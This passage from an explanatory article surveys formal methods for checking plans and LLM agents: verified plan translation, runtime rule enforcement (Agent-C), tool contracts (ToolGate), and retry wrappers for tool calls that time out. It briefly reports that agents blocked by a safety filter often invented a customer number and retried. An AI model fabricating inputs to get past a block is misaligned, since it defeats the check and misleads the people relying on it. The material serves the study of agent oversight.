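An error in the translator would be more dangerous, because the certificate would then be correct for the wrong problem. Wang and Abdulaziz therefore used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that if the planning problem has a plan, the network has a run that reaches the goal state. So if the network has no such run, the problem has no plan. Earlier researchers had given only informal arguments for this kind of translation.

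In the translation, each action has its own automaton and two clocks, which measure the time since the action last started and last ended. A counter for each fact records how many running actions need that fact to stay true. While a robot is moving through the doorway, for example, the counter for "door open" is at least 1, so no robot can start closing the door.

Some earlier translations allowed only one action to start or end at a time. If solving a problem required two robots to act at exactly the same moment, such a translation could make the problem appear to have no plan. The new translation allows simultaneous events that don't interfere, so a "no plan" result also rules out plans with such events.

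The chain of proofs still has a gap. Wang and Abdulaziz use a simpler definition of a valid plan than the verified validator of 2022 does. They expect the two definitions to agree on the features they support, but have left the proof to future work.

### Language models as planners

A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text. Many companies now use language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. An agent's plan is the sequence of calls it makes.

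Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying safety rules for such agents and checking that they follow them. They sort the studies partly by when the check takes place:

- Fifteen studies check before the agent acts. One of the tools, AgentProof, examines the diagram of an agent's possible steps and takes less than a second for diagrams of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 55 percent failed its test for a human approval step. But the diagram has to exist in advance, whereas most agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.
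- Eight studies check during operation. These methods can handle plans that develop step by step, but they can't assess steps that the agent has not yet generated.
- Six studies check afterwards, often by asking another language model to judge the result. This can help the agent improve, but it comes too late to prevent harm and gives no formal guarantee.

The remaining nine studies don't set a particular time for checking plans. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, without start times or durations. Rules about such a plan can require an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening their account, but can't limit how long these steps take.

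One system they summarise, Agent-C, enforces rules of this kind while the language model is writing a tool call. A solver checks the partly written call against the rules and blocks any continuation that would violate them, so the model has to write a permitted call. In tests on retail and airline tasks, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 77.4 to 100 percent. GPT-5's task completion score also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

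The solver provides a formal reason to expect full compliance with the rules as written, but the gain in completed tasks was only measured and might differ on other tasks.

In a different study, a filter stopped up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions of two fairly small language models that handled customer requests, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the filter blocked a call, an agent would often invent a customer number and try again. Agent-C may have avoided this problem because it guides the model to a permitted call, whereas the filter only refused the bad one. The two systems were tested with different models, so the results don't confirm this explanation.

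Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence for nine main claims in the field. Seven received the lowest rating, including the claims about full compliance and about the drawbacks of blocking, mostly because they rest on one or two studies of narrow tasks.

### Errors in the formula

A language model can also translate a person's instructions into a planning problem or a temporal-logic formula, which a conventional planner or checker uses. If the translation is wrong, the checker may approve a plan that violates the person's instructions.

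Suppose the owner of the can-clearing robot says, "Don't open the grippers until you are at the depot." A language model could translate this in two ways:

- The grippers stay closed until the robot first reaches the depot.
- Whenever the robot opens its grippers while holding a can, it is at the depot.

A model checker can't determine which formula the owner meant. Both are well-formed and fit the robot's first delivery, but the first formula lets the robot drop the second can anywhere, because it has already been at the depot once. The first formula also prevents the robot from opening its grippers to pick up the first can if they start closed.

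Dantas and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions into planning problems. Of its translations, 96.1 percent followed the rules of the planning language, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make such errors, but they show that a translation can follow all the language's rules and still describe the wrong problem.

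Some systems ask the user about ambiguous instructions, and others split long instructions into simpler ones. Dantas and colleagues found that both methods reduce errors, but neither guarantees a correct translation. In another study they cover, GPT-5 judged whether plans obeyed given rules by translating them for a model checker. It scored 96.3 percent on a measure that counts both missed violations and false alarms, but nobody had confirmed that its translations of the plans were correct.

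### Contracts for tools

Contracts for individual tools are easier to write, because a tool's documentation usually lists its inputs and outputs. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a precondition and a postcondition, as in a Hoare triple. The system keeps a list of trusted facts separate from the conversation, and the language model can call a tool only if these facts satisfy the tool's precondition. The system adds the tool's result to the list only if the result satisfies the postcondition, and otherwise discards it.

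For example, a tool that cancels an order might require an order number that an earlier search has confirmed. If the language model invents a number, the precondition fails and the tool is not called.

Liu and colleagues tested this with four language models on two sets of tasks. The table below gives GPT-5.2's average success rate on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark with realistic tools for navigation, financial analysis and managing software repositories.

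| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls | 36.0% |
| ToolGate without contracts | 37.6% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate with both | 57.0% |

Removing the postconditions lowered the score by 10.8 percentage points, and removing the preconditions lowered it by 4.5. With both in place, the system rejected 29.4 percent of tool calls on this benchmark, 17.6 percent before execution and 11.8 percent after. The contracts therefore seem to account for most of the improvement over ReAct. The lead over ToolChain* is less certain because the published percentages are consistent with 33 repository tasks and 40 financial tasks, so the lead is only two tasks in each group.

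The design guarantees that only results that satisfy their contracts can enter the list of trusted facts, whichever language model is used. It doesn't guarantee that the task succeeds, and a result can satisfy a weak contract and still be false. Discarding a result also doesn't undo what the tool did. If a payment service charges a customer and then returns a garbled receipt, the trusted facts stay the same even though the customer has paid. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test environment was largely static and didn't reproduce problems such as network delays.

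### Calls that time out after taking effect

In a timed plan, the end of an action is a definite event, and later actions can rely on its effects. A tool call has no such event that the agent can observe directly. It receives a response, or it stops waiting after a set time. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana examine four ways in which the response can differ from what happened:

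- The call times out, but the action takes effect anyway.
- The action takes effect, but a check soon afterwards still shows the old data.
- Only part of the action takes effect, even though the tool may report success.
- Another process has changed the data since the agent last read it, so the action fails.

An agent that treats every timeout as a failure may pay a bill twice. The proposed remedy is a wrapper, a small program between the agent and the tool. When the response is unclear, the wrapper waits and then checks whether the call had its intended effect. It repeats the call only if the effect is missing, and holds off if the check is inconclusive. Each call also carries a key, so a tool that supports such keys can recognise and ignore a repeated call.

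Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulation that deliberately caused such failures. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to enter an invoice. They compared the wrapper with a simple agent on both tasks at three levels of failure, with 25 runs for each combination of method, task and level, 300 in total. Both methods used the same language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and faced the same sequence of failures.

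They report significantly fewer duplicate actions with the wrapper and a similar rate of completed tasks. The comparison is tilted in the wrapper's favour, though, because they instructed the simple agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A sensible programmer might write a better agent than that without the wrapper.

The study offers no proof, and a check alone can't prevent every duplicate. Suppose a booking service can take up to 40 seconds to act, and the agent stops waiting after 30. If the wrapper checks at second 35, it finds no booking and repeats the call. The first booking then appears at second 40, and the second appears later. Keys would let the service recognise the second call as a repeat. Otherwise, the wrapper needs a rely condition that no call takes effect more than 40 seconds after the agent sends it, and it must wait at least that long before it retries.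 If new data can take another 5 seconds to become visible, it must wait at least 45 seconds.

The printed algorithm also mishandles a retry made in its last round. It reads the response only at the beginning of each round, so it reports failure without reading the response to that retry. The experiments allowed only one retry, so if the program followed the printed version, it would report every retry as a failure, and the agent might then order the same action again. The key might not prevent a duplicate, because it depends partly on the time of the call and may have changed by then.

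Even a handwritten formula can leave out part of the task. The paper's postcondition for activating a customer checks the customer's status and that an activation time exists. It doesn't check the welcome message, so an agent that sent five would still satisfy it.

### Progress by a deadline

None of these studies of language-model agents proves that a task will be finished by a deadline. Agent-C and *ToolGate* enforce conditions on calls and results, but an agent can satisfy all of them without finishing its task. The wrapper for unreliable tools limits the number of retries, but not the total time a task takes. The studies measured their improvements in task completion and did not prove them.

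Combining the two approaches in this section could give such a proof for a single plan. A language model would propose a timed plan, and a checker like that of Panjkovic and colleagues would accept it only if it met the deadline in every run of the platform model. The platform model would need limits on how long each tool can take, and someone would have to establish these for every outside service.

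The time for planning and checking also counts towards the deadline. If the language model and the checker together take two minutes, a plan that starts at minute 0 is out of date before the rover can use it. The plan would have to start at a time by which both programs are sure to have finished. If the checker rejects the first plan, the language model may need several more attempts, and nothing in these studies limits how many. Like the aircraft on the taxiway, the rover would therefore need a checked fallback plan and enough time left to carry it out.
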